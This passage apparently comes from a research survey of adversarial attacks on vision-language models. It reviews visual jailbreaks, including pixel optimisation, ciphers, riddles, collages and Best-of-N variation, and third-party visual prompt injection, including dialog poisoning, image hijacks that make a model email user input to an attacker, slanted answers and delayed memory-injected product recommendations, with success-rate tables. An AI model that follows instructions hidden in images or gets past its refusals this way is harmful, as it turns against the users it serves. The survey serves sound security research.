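*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. Earlier attacks computed a picture that helped a model continue text that was already abusive. Kim and colleagues suspected that such pictures mostly amplify abuse and do little to overcome a refusal. To test this, they gave two models an ordinary picture and inserted the opening of a sentence into the models' answers. The continuations were almost never harmful after the least toxic openings, but were harmful about 20% of the time after the most toxic ones.

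The paper's own method adjusts an image's pixels so that an abusive word becomes more likely after a harmless phrase, and it mixes in some of the older training. The attack needs the model's weights and has a pixel budget of 32/255. For each model, it uses the same image for every request.

The table shows results on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Perspective and Detoxify are toxicity classifiers, and an answer counts as harmful if it scores above 0.5 on any of six attributes, such as threats. Llama Guard 3 labels answers safe or unsafe. GPT-4o grades them from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as harmful. "Older attack" means a picture computed to make the model continue abusive text.

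| Model and judge | Ordinary picture | Older attack | Benign-to-Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, Perspective | 1.2% | 4.8% | 43.5% |
| InstructBLIP, Detoxify | 0.6% | 7.8% | 44.3% |
| InstructBLIP, Llama Guard 3 | 62.1% | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| InstructBLIP, GPT-4o | 14.3% | 48.3% | 76.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Perspective | 0.1% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Detoxify | 0.0% | 0.8% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Llama Guard 3 | 16.9% | 25.5% | 58.6% |
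| LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o | 9.2% | 15.9% | 47.5% |

All four judges score the new pictures as more effective than the older ones, but their scores for ordinary pictures differ enormously. With an ordinary picture, InstructBLIP's answers were almost never rude, but Llama Guard labelled 62.1% of them unsafe. The model was probably already helping with most of the harmful requests in polite language. Kim and colleagues write that both models keep strong safety alignment with ordinary pictures, but only the toxicity classifiers' scores support that claim.

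The order reverses on a set of unfinished sentences chosen to provoke abuse, where LLaVA-1.5 with an ordinary picture scored 45.1% by Perspective and 12.9% by Llama Guard.

The effect of the pixel budget depends on the judge. When Kim and colleagues raised the budget for InstructBLIP from 32/255 to 255/255, which removes the limit, the rate of harmful output on AdvBench fell from 43.7% to 5.4% according to Detoxify but rose slightly, from 80.8% to 82.9%, according to Llama Guard.

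"Benign" in the paper's title describes the text used to compute the pictures, though the title suggests that an honest user with an ordinary question could receive toxic text. The result would matter most for that user, but the tests used harmful requests or sentences likely to provoke abuse, so the measured rates apply to a malicious user. A malicious user gains little from swearing and would care more about whether the answers were useful. Kim and colleagues used the StrongREJECT requests in one of their tests but not its rubric. Their GPT-4o judge is given only the answer and is instructed to give the top grade to a sentence calling human beings the worst creatures on Earth.

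For an honest user, a toxicity classifier would be a reasonable way to measure harm, since an unrequested insult harms the user when they read it. A simple experiment is missing, which would pair the same pictures with everyday questions and count the insults. The pictures might well produce insults in that setting, because Kim and colleagues computed them with the user's text left blank, but these results are not enough to estimate how often.

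### Counting attempts

The success rate per attempt isn't enough to estimate the expected harm, because attackers differ in how many attempts they get and how many successes they need. The rates in the following examples are hypothetical.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 20, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or the 64% mentioned earlier. It passes 95% after 59 attempts. This is the right measure for a malicious user who can keep trying and needs only one good answer, provided they can recognise it. Anyone can recognise an insult, but a person who needs instructions for making a poison may not know which of twenty answers is correct.

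Suppose instead that a third party puts a picture online and 10,000 honest users each show it to a model once. The expected number of harmful answers is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. The chance of at least one is practically 100%, but that figure doesn't measure the scale of the harm. Each user's risk is still 5%.

| What the attacker wants | Relevant figure | Value at 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden answer, with 20 tries | Chance of at least one success | 64% |
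| To mislead one particular user, who asks once | Success rate per attempt | 5% |
| To mislead as many of 10,000 users as possible | Expected number of successes | 500 |
| To make any one of 20 agents leak a password they share | Chance of at least one success | 64% |

The last row is visual prompt injection, but it uses the same formula as the jailbreak in the first row because the right figure depends on the attacker's goal rather than the name of the attack.

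The expected number doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are independent, but the spread around it does. If all 10,000 are independent, the total will almost always fall between about 450 and 550. But if everyone asks the same question and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the picture works on everybody or nobody. If the attacker thinks there is a 5% chance that it works, the expected number is still 500, but the actual number will be 0 or 10,000.

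Attempts are also not independent when a malicious user repeats an input to a model with no randomness, as in Carlini and colleagues' experiments. Twenty identical attempts are then no more likely to succeed than one, so the user has to change something each time.

Even when a model's responses vary randomly, some requests get through more easily than others, so the same average success rate can mean different things for a user who keeps trying. Suppose the average is 5%. If every request succeeds 5% of the time, twenty attempts at one request have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If one request in ten succeeds half the time and the rest never do, the chance for a randomly chosen request is about 10%. If one request in twenty always works and the rest never do, the chance stays at 5% however often the user tries. As long as repeated attempts at a request are independent and equally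 likely to work, 64% is the highest chance that twenty attempts can give with an average of 5%. A user who learns from each refusal may do better, and a service that suspends accounts after a few refusals can keep the chance well below 64%.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a model that refuses twenty attempts has an 18% chance of having at least one refusal marked as harmful.

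Results from a small number of attempts can also be misleading. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues shrank the forbidden text in a picture shown to Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. With one answer per request, the attack's success rate rose by 7 percentage points, which looked statistically significant. When they averaged three answers per request, the rise was 1.2 points and could easily have been chance. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of the success rate per attempt, but a malicious user with three tries would want to know the chance that at least one answer is harmful, which the average doesn't give.

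## What does a picture add when the user is the attacker?

The attacker with three tries in the last example is a malicious user, the kind of attacker most jailbreak papers assume. One person writes the text, chooses the picture, reads the answer and decides what to try next. In the earlier notation, this attacker sets t and i and receives y. The operator sets s, and h contains the attacker's earlier turns and the model's replies.

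No honest user sees the picture, so a malicious user only needs to hide the attack from the provider, the company that serves the model. The provider may filter inputs and outputs or suspend accounts. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't need to hide the attack at all.

But a malicious user can also simply type the request. A picture helps them only if it gets answers that text alone would not.

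### One picture for many requests

An early demonstration came from Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They then adjusted a picture's pixels to make a model as likely as possible to produce those sentences. If y₁ to y₆₆ are the sentences, they searched for the picture i with the smallest value of

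L(i) = −log P(y₁ | i) − log P(y₂ | i) − … − log P(y₆₆ | i)

Each term is large when the model is unlikely to write that sentence and approaches zero as the sentence's probability approaches 1. The formula contains no user text, so the attacker can compute the picture once and later pair it with any request.

A malicious user knows their own request, but a picture that works for any harmful request can still be useful because it can be shared. Qi and colleagues point out that such a picture could spread over the internet. One person with the model's weights could compute it, and anyone could then use it without special knowledge.

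The researchers attacked three open models: MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, both built on Vicuna, and a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had stronger safety training. In the most detailed test, they gave MiniGPT-4 pictures paired with 40 harmful requests, read ten answers to each request, and counted those that complied.

| Input alongside the request | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
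|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Computed picture, budget 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Computed picture, no budget | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Computed text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences that the picture was optimised for were insults and expressions of hatred. None contained instructions for crimes, yet the picture also made the model less likely to refuse requests for them. Qi and colleagues compare this to retraining a model on a few examples, except that the attacker changes the input instead of the model.

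MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, though, since it already complied with about half of the requests about violence and crime when given an ordinary picture. The figures in the last column are also consistent with a category of only three requests, which would make them very imprecise. LLaVA was a harder target, but the main result for it is about rudeness. Given sentence openings chosen to provoke abuse, it produced toxic text 9.2% of the time without an attack and 52.3% with one. This doesn't measure how often a malicious user would get useful instructions.

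The computed text in the last row had the same objective and the same length in tokens as the picture. It took about twelve times as much computation as the picture and did worse than the unrestricted picture in every category. On violence and crime, the model complied less often with the computed text than with an ordinary picture and no attack. Qi and colleagues caution that better methods of searching for text might narrow the gap.

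### What to compare a picture with

A high success rate for a picture attack can have several causes. The model might have answered the plain request anyway. It might refuse less often when any picture is present. Or the attacker may have disguised the request in a way that would work just as well in typed text. *Every Picture Tells a Dangerous Story* (2026) points out that some attacks on VLMs make no use of the picture and just reuse text jailbreaks.

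Separating these causes takes four conditions:

| Condition | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Plain request, typed | Whether there is a refusal to overcome |
| Plain request, typed, with an unrelated picture | Whether the presence of any picture weakens the refusal |
| Disguised request, typed | How much the disguise achieves by itself |
| Disguised request, in a picture | How much the whole attack achieves |

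The picture's contribution is the difference between the last two conditions, provided that nothing else changes. The first two are necessary because an answer that the model would have given anyway can't be attributed to the picture.

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues ran the first two conditions with 313 requests from StrongREJECT. The next table compares these conditions with three of the published attacks the researchers tested. The first writes the request in a picture, the second spreads parts of it across a collage, and the third writes it in a disguised form.

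| Model | Plain request | With unrelated picture | Written request | Collage | Disguised writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0% | 28% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1% | 32% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13% | 29% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.7% | 4.8% | 29% | 60% | 96% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% | 73% | 84% | 78% |

All five models refused most plain requests, and adding an unrelated picture made little difference. The attacks therefore got the models to answer requests they would usually have refused, and the mere presence of a picture doesn't explain this.

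But the attacks also changed the text, so these figures don't show that vision was responsible. The attacker moved the forbidden request into the picture and typed a harmless-looking message in its place. For GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1.3% to 81% when the researchers changed the picture, the typed message and the form of the request together. An attacker can also disguise a request in typed text, but the controls don't include this.

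*Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. On open models, it compares words in a picture with a typed version of the attack plus a single white pixel, so that both versions contain a picture. The paper concludes that the models' refusals were stronger against typed text.

### The same disguise in both forms

The most extensive matched comparison comes from Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*. They built four attacks, each of which leaves the forbidden idea for the model to work out:

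- A cipher replaces the words of the request with symbols and supplies a key.
- A replaced object puts something harmless, such as a banana, where the scene implies something dangerous.
- A replaced word does the same with writing in a picture, such as the title on a book cover.
- A riddle expresses the missing idea as an analogy.

Each attack has a text version. The text cipher, for example, uses invented words instead of symbols, and the two replacement attacks share one in which a harmless word stands in for a harmful one. The researchers tested six models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of five attempts succeeded, except in the riddle rows, which count success with any combination of the riddles tried.

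| Disguise and form | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, text | 10.7% | 5.7% | 15.1% | 89.3% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Cipher, picture | 40.9% | 8.2% | 14.5% | 97.5% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Replacement, text | 8.1% | 16.9% | 19.0% | 58.8% | 39.0% | 29.5% |
| Replaced object, picture | 4.1% | 11.5% | 45.6% | 52.0% | 41.1% | 35.6% |
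| Replaced word, picture | 12.9% | 14.4% | 48.6% | 32.8% | 58.1% | 51.5% |
| Riddle, text | 39.6% | 24.5% | – | 67.9% | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| Riddle, picture | 13.8% | 13.2% | 6.3% | 52.2% | 38.4% | 29.6% |

The paper's abstract highlights the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, where pictures succeeded on 40.9% of requests and text on 10.7%, the largest lead for pictures in the table. Pictures did better in 11 of the 23 matched pairs and text in 12. Text riddles succeeded more often than picture riddles on every model tested with both. Some differences are tiny, such as GPT-5.2's rise from 5.7% to 8.2% on the cipher, which amounts to four requests.

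Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to pictures, and the cipher result on Claude Haiku and the replacement results on Gemini 3.1 Pro support this. They also call the failure systematic and broadly reproducible, but the table as a whole doesn't support that, because the direction of the gap depends on both the model and the disguise.

Whether a picture helps can also depend on the number of attempts. On Claude Haiku, replaced words in pictures succeeded less often than text with one attempt (3.6% against 6.1%) but more often with five (12.9% against 8.1%). In the paper's main text, only full compliance counts as success for this attack, but in an appendix partial answers count too, so the success rates in the replaced-word row may be somewhat too high.

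A failed attack doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused. The researchers' judges, three language models voting by majority, also recorded when a model misunderstood the task. For the cipher on Claude Haiku, the answers across all attempts divide as follows:

| Version | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Picture | 45.8% | 37.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% |

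Refusals fell by about 49 percentage points, but full compliance rose by less than 10 points because the model often misread the picture. The success rate therefore understates how much the picture reduced refusals. Azulay and colleagues suggest that these attacks may work better as models improve at interpreting pictures. That is plausible, but a model that understands the picture may also recognise that it should refuse.

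Misunderstanding also accounts for much of the gap on riddles. In a separate tally, Claude Haiku misunderstood the riddle in 25.0% of its answers to text and 60.0% of its answers to pictures, while its compliance fell from 40.4% to 13.9%. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the whole drop, because compliance also fell from 54% to 35% among answers where the model didn't misunderstand. Perhaps the picture riddles it could solve were those with the most obviously forbidden answers.

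These comparisons supply the third and fourth conditions, but the main results leave out the first two. That omission matters for milder requests. In one of the "successes" shown for GPT-5.2, the model listed tools for collecting email addresses from websites, which it might also have done if asked directly.

### Which part of the picture matters?

Even when a picture clearly helps an attacker, it's hard to say why. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues studied this by keeping the harmful instruction the same and changing other parts of the picture. Many of their tests used the collage attack, which puts parts of the request in three of twelve tiles and fills the other nine with distracting pictures.

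The original explanation for that attack was that visual complexity distracts the model from safety. If so, nine different distractors should work better than one picture repeated nine times. On Gemma-3-4B, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time with the repeated picture and 45.4% with nine different ones. On Qwen3-VL-8B, success rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, which could easily be chance. The variety of distractors doesn't seem to matter much, although this test didn't measure the effect of the number of tiles.

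The relevance of the scenes to the request affected attack success on one model. The researchers generated scenes for each request, then shuffled them so that each request appeared with scenes made for a different one. On Qwen3-VL-8B, this lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. The number of tiles, the source of the scenes and two measures of visual detail stayed the same, so this drop is the only result the researchers attribute to a single measured property. The other four models in the main comparison showed no statistically significant drop.

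The drop may occur because matching scenes help the attack, or because harmful scenes on another subject make the model more cautious. Qwen refused more often with the shuffled scenes, which fits both explanations. A test with harmless generated scenes would help to separate them, but the researchers didn't run one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results are hard to interpret because Anthropic's API blocked some requests before they reached the model. It blocked 41.5% of requests with matching scenes, but only about 1% of those with shuffled scenes. So a picture that helps an attack against the model could, in principle, also make the API more likely to block the request. But the picture's relevance can't be the only trigger, because the API also blocked all 313 requests in which random noise filled the distractor tiles.

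One of the larger differences came from the collage's padding and borders, which nobody had designed to weaken refusals. Two versions with different padding and borders had success rates of 60% and 41% on Gemma-3-4B. The researchers collected only one answer per request for each version, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is larger than the effect of relevance on Qwen.

### Is vision always the weaker side?

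If superficial changes can matter that much, a malicious user may not need to understand why a picture works, because they can vary it at random and keep trying. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on text, pictures and sound in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They made thousands of random variations of each request and stopped when one got a harmful answer. They varied the spelling and capitalisation of text requests, and the appearance and position of requests written in pictures.

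Pictures consistently did worse than text on the same model. After 7,200 attempts per request, text had succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o and pictures on 56%. Pictures succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 50% for text, although text had 10,000 attempts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 33% and 78%, again with more attempts for text. (Elsewhere the paper gives 56% for pictures on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apparently after only 500 attempts, which is inconsistent with 33% after 7,200.)

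Although these results are from 2024, they refute the claim that vision is always the weaker side. They don't show that text is generally weaker, because the researchers scrambled letters in typed requests but not in pictures, and scrambling may be a stronger attack than changing a font.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, reports a case in which a picture did help the attacker. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how the team posed as a malicious user with access to a VLM's API. The model usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when the team wrote malicious instructions over a picture. They judged the image input "much more vulnerable" and blamed insufficient safety training. They don't name the model or give success rates, so the case shows that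 such a gap can occur but not how large it was. They also call the technique prompt injection, although the attacker was the user.

The team's attack needed no access to the model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that basic techniques often work as well as computed ones, and sometimes better. But a simple technique can work on one model and fail on a closely related one. Azulay and colleagues wrote requests in pictures and succeeded on 33.0% of them with one attempt each against Claude Haiku 4.5. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues did the same against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded on only 1%. The two studies used different requests and judges, which may explain part of the gap.

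A malicious user doesn't have to choose between text and pictures anyway. They can try text first and use pictures for the requests that remain. Pictures then add only the requests that succeed with a picture but not with text. If text succeeds on a share a of requests and pictures on a share b, the added share lies between

max(0, b − a) and min(b, 1 − a)

It is smallest when the two attacks succeed on as many of the same requests as possible, and largest when they succeed on as few of the same requests as possible.

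| Attack | Text succeeds | Pictures succeed | Pictures add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 of 159 requests | 65 of 159 | 48 to 65 requests |
| Riddle on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 of 159 requests | 22 of 159 | 0 to 22 requests |
| Best-of-N on GPT-4o | 87% of requests | 56% | 0 to 13 percentage points |

Researchers who test text and picture versions of the same requests could report the exact figure, since they know which requests succeeded in each form. They would also need to account for the extra attempts. A user who tries five texts and then five pictures has made ten attempts, so the fair comparison is with ten text attempts.

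## How can someone else's picture turn the model against an honest user?

A malicious user can fall back on typed text when a picture fails. A third-party attacker usually can't, because the picture is all they control. Their attack has five steps:

1. The attacker turns an ordinary picture i into an altered version i′, by changing its pixels or adding writing.
2. The attacker puts i′ where someone will come across it, such as on a website or in an email.
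3. An honest user gives i′ to a VLM, or an agent working for the user opens it.
4. The user asks an ordinary question t.
5. The model produces y = M(s, h, t, i′), which serves the attacker, and the user or a program acts on it.

The attacker takes no part after step 2. They normally don't see the question or the answer, so the answer has to be useful to them unread. For example, it might send the user to a fake login page or make a program email the user's data to the attacker.

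### The user as carrier

Step 3 can happen even if the model has no access to the web. Earlier work had studied models that process web pages and emails, but Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* that an honest user can carry the attack to an isolated model. For example, a recruiter might upload the photograph from an attacker's CV.

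The researchers attacked two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. They first wrote the instruction in the picture, which didn't work on either model. They then looked for a picture whose embedding matched that of the typed instruction. This failed too, because picture and text encoders produce very different numbers even for related content. They succeeded by computing pixel changes that made a chosen answer more likely, token by token. One picture made PandaGPT reply with a phishing message.

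The same method can affect the rest of the conversation, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call dialog poisoning. The attacker chooses an instruction w and computes a picture that makes the model output w as its first answer. The chatbot then stores that answer in the conversation history and reads it again at the next turn. With ‖ for "followed by", the two turns are:

y₁ = M(s, h, t₁, i′) = w

y₂ = M(s, h ‖ t₁ ‖ w, t₂, i′)

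The attacker can't write to the conversation history, but the model's replies become part of it, and the model tends to follow instructions in it. In one example, a picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate for the rest of the conversation. Another picture contained an instruction to tell the user how to burn down a house, which the user had not asked about.

The user can read w in the first answer, so an attentive user would notice the attack. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker could paraphrase the instruction. They give worked examples but no success rates. They had the models' weights, set no limit on the pixel changes, and opened every conversation by asking for a description. The examples prove the attack is possible but don't show how often it would work on people who ask other questions.

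### Forcing a caption

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, measured success rates. They limited the pixel changes to 1/255 or 4/255 so that an honest user would be unlikely to notice them. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model, using its weights. The task was captioning, with a fixed text prompt and no question from the user. An attack succeeded if the caption contained the attacker's exact sentence.

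OpenFlamingo can also take example pictures with captions before the picture it has to describe. The researchers tested attackers who could alter only that last picture and attackers who could also alter the examples.

| Attacker's sentence and pixel budget | No examples | Four examples, only the queried picture altered | Four examples, all five pictures altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password", 1/255 | 51.7% | 53.2% | 86.0% |
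| "Please reset your password", 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A false report of vaccine side effects, 1/255 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| A false report of vaccine side effects, 4/255 | 83.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Four unaltered examples of correct captioning did not protect the model. At the smaller budget, the attack worked much better when the attacker altered the examples as well, but the operator normally chooses the example pictures. The 53.2% figure therefore applies to an outsider who publishes one picture, and the 86.0% figure to an attacker who can also tamper with the operator's examples.

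The vaccine sentence is twice as long as the password message. An exact match needs every token to be right, so it is harder to make the model produce a longer sentence. Success also depends on computation. In a separate test on 100 pictures at 1/255, the success rate rose from 56% with 500 rounds of pixel adjustment to 83% with 5,000. The table uses 500 rounds, the most the researchers' computing budget allowed, so an attacker with more computing power would probably do better.

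Making a caption wrong is much easier than forcing the model to write a particular one. After ten rounds, attempts to force a particular caption had succeeded 0% of the time. In the same number of rounds, an attack that only tried to make captions wrong lowered the model's score for matching human captions to 38.6, compared with 84.0 for unaltered pictures in the main test. A paper that counts any wrong answer as a success will therefore report far higher success rates than one that requires a particular answer.

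### One picture for any request

Schlarmann and Hein knew exactly what text would accompany the picture. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) worked without that knowledge. To make pictures that would work with unknown questions, they averaged over 52,000 everyday instructions, then tested most of the pictures with 1,000 instructions they had held back. They had the weights of the target model, a version of LLaVA built on a safety-trained language model.

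They tried four attacks:

- **Fixed sentence:** whatever the user asks, the model replies with an invitation to download something from a malicious website.
- **Leaked text:** the model copies the user's input into a command that emails it to the attacker.
- **False belief:** the model answers as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome.
- **Jailbreak:** the model complies with harmful requests. Here the researchers treat the user as the attacker.

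| Pixel budget | Fixed sentence | Leaked text | False belief | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% | 92% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% | 92% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% | 64% |

The leaked-text attack doesn't require the attacker to see the model's output, because the command the model writes would send them the data. It does require a program that executes such commands, and the researchers checked only whether the model wrote a correct one.

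The false-belief attack needed a different method because writing thousands of suitable example answers by hand would have been difficult. Bailey and colleagues typed the false claim into a prompt and recorded the probability the model gave each possible token. They then computed a picture that produced similar probabilities without the typed claim. With this picture, the model applied the claim as well as repeating it. When asked which river runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber.

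According to the paper's abstract, all four attacks succeed more than 80% of the time and need only small changes to the picture. But the false-belief attack reached 85% only with no limit on the changes. When changes were limited to 8/255, it succeeded on one of the 20 test questions (5%).

A website owner who targets an agent may control only part of the screenshot it reads. When the researchers could alter only a square in a fixed position, covering 7% of the picture, the fixed-sentence attack still succeeded 95% of the time, but the leaked-text attack fell to 4%. When the square's position varied, the fixed-sentence attack needed a square covering about half the picture to work reliably. An agent whose user scrolls or resizes the window is therefore harder to attack than these success rates suggest.

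All of these attacks need the whole model's weights. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in Pieces*, needed only the image encoder, which many VLMs take from a public source. They computed a harmless-looking picture whose embedding was close to that of a picture of something forbidden. They then paired it with a vague typed request for instructions on making the thing shown, and the language model combined the two. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had failed to match a picture's embedding to that of typed text, and Shayegani and colleagues also had much less success when the target was typed text than when it was another picture.

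They present this as a jailbreak in which one person supplies both the picture and the text. In principle, an honest user could supply the text by accident. Someone who sees a harmless picture and asks how to make the object in it might get instructions for making a weapon. Most people wouldn't use those instructions, so the more practical danger is that the attacker can change what the model recognizes in the picture while the user still sees the original object.

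### Answers with a slant

A user who asks for a recipe and gets an invitation to download a tourist guide will probably suspect that something is wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, tried to avoid raising suspicion by using pictures that slant the model's answer but still let it address the user's question. In one example, a user asks about a share-price chart, and the model describes the chart accurately but interprets it more optimistically or pessimistically depending on the hidden alteration.

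They define success with two conditions. Let z be the slant the attacker wants:

- α(y, z) = 1 if answer y has slant z.
- β(t, i, y) = 1 if y is an appropriate answer to question t about picture i.

The attacker wants both to equal 1. For each picture, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions about it and answer them with the chosen slant. They used 40 of the questions to adjust the pixels, with a budget of 32/255, and the other 60 to test the result. The test covered 15 pictures and three open models. The table gives the share of answers with each slant, before and after the alteration.

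| Slant | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18% → 44% | 13% → 41% | 11% → 43% |
| Negative | 16% → 33% | 3% → 5% | 26% → 18% |
| Republican | 0% → 45% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 27% |
| Democratic | 0% → 38% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 37% |
| Advertises a cryptocurrency | 0% → 51% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 49% |
| Includes the attacker's web address | 0% → 22% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 31% |

Most of the alterations moved the answers in the intended direction, but the negative slant barely affected LLaVA and made InstructBLIP less negative than before. Zhang and colleagues describe the pictures as about as effective as typing the instruction, though the results varied. LLaVA gave positive answers 68% of the time with a typed instruction and 41% of the time with an altered picture. For the cryptocurrency advertisement, the pictures worked better than typed instructions on all three models.

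ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers to be relevant to the question and the picture, which is the paper's most important result for a third-party attacker. In its tests of pictures made with Qi and colleagues' jailbreak method, none of the answers were relevant. A malicious user who wants abusive output won't mind that, but an honest user would see at once that the model had gone wrong.

The paper reports α and β separately, so we have to work out how often an answer met both conditions. For the two political slants, an average of 41.5% of MiniGPT-4's answers were slanted as intended, and 93% were relevant. Even if every irrelevant answer was slanted, at least 41.5 + 93 − 100 = 34.5% were both slanted and relevant.

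These slanted answers may not count as harmful content. Developers don't train models to refuse requests for a cheerful description of a picture, and a user is free to ask for a Republican reading of a photograph. The attack isn't a jailbreak, because the picture doesn't have to overcome a refusal. It is still visual prompt injection, because the answer serves the attacker and the user didn't ask for the slant.

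The earlier harm criterion H(y, r) can't express this because it leaves out what the user asked for, so it has to become H(y, r, t). It also has to be statistical, because MiniGPT-4 gave positive answers 18% of the time without any attack, and nobody can tell from one positive answer whether the picture was altered. The attack's effect is the rise of 26 percentage points over that rate.

Defining "harmful content" as only what a model should have refused seems too narrow, because it excludes self-interpreting images. A slanted reading of a share-price chart could harm an investor far more than an insult would.

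### An effect that waits

The attacks so far either change the model's first answer about the picture or can be noticed in it. But in a chat, the model usually keeps processing the picture at every later turn. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, built an attack that uses this. For example, a user finds an appealing photograph of a landmark, asks a chatbot where it is, and gets the right answer. They chat about other things, and when they eventually ask which stock to buy, the model recommends GameStop.

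Dialog poisoning also affects later turns, but it puts a readable instruction in the conversation history. This attack stays in the image's pixels, and the user sees no sign of it in the text until the topic comes up.

To compute the picture, the attacker looks for the pixel changes that maximise

log P(a | t₁, i′) + log P(b | c, t, i′)

Here a is a correct answer to the opening question t₁, b is the attacker's message, t is the question that should trigger it, and c is the conversation up to that point. The first term keeps the model's opening answer normal. The second makes the model likely to output the attacker's message once the user asks the trigger question. The attacker doesn't know how long the conversation will last, so the computation switches between versions of c with different lengths.

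The researchers tested three open models with a pixel budget of 8/255. Besides the stock tip, the attacker's messages recommended a particular phone, a car that doesn't exist and a political party. An attack counted as successful only if the message appeared after the trigger and none of its keywords had appeared earlier. This demanding test suits an attack meant to go unnoticed.

The attack worked on at least some pictures for every combination of model and message. It could succeed on the 27th turn, although the computation used conversations of at most eight turns. It also worked when the question was reworded and in conversations not used in the computation. When the researchers adapted their 2023 method to the same task, it failed almost completely after the first turn.

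The models sometimes added arguments of their own. One listed safety features of the nonexistent car, and another wrote that it had bought GameStop shares earlier that day. The attack could also produce clumsy answers, as in one of the paper's sample conversations, where the model recommended an Apple iMac to someone who wanted a car and then explained that an iMac is a computer.

Average success rates probably understate the danger, because an attacker can compute many pictures, test them in private and publish only the ones that work. The user's conversation will differ from the attacker's tests, but the published pictures will still work more often than the average one.

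The trigger questions make the attacker's task easier because someone who asks which phone to buy has already invited a recommendation. The picture only has to determine which phone the model recommends, without making it abandon the user's request. The attack ends if the user starts a new conversation without the picture, whereas the altered configuration file in the OpenClaw experiment persisted across sessions.

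### Four requirements for a realistic attack

Chen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks had it easy in one way or another. They set out four requirements for a practical attack by a third party:

- **Realistic request:** the user asks for something specific about the picture, and the attacker's instruction has to compete with that request.
- **Picture only:** the attacker can't change the user's text, the system prompt, the tools or the conversation history.
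- **Attacker's goal:** the model has to do a particular harmful thing that the attacker has chosen, beyond giving a worse answer or changing its style.
- **Closed models:** the attack has to work on leading models that the attacker can reach only by sending queries.

The next table grades the attacks in this section against these requirements. The grades for the attacks by Bailey and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues follow those of Chen and colleagues, who did not grade the other earlier attacks listed.

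| Attack | Realistic request | Picture only | Attacker's goal | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Partly: the user always begins by asking for a description | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Schlarmann and Hein, forced captions | No: a fixed captioning prompt | Yes, if the examples are untouched | Yes | Not tested |
| Bailey and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
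| Schlarmann and Hein, delayed effect | Partly: the trigger question invites the attacker's message | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
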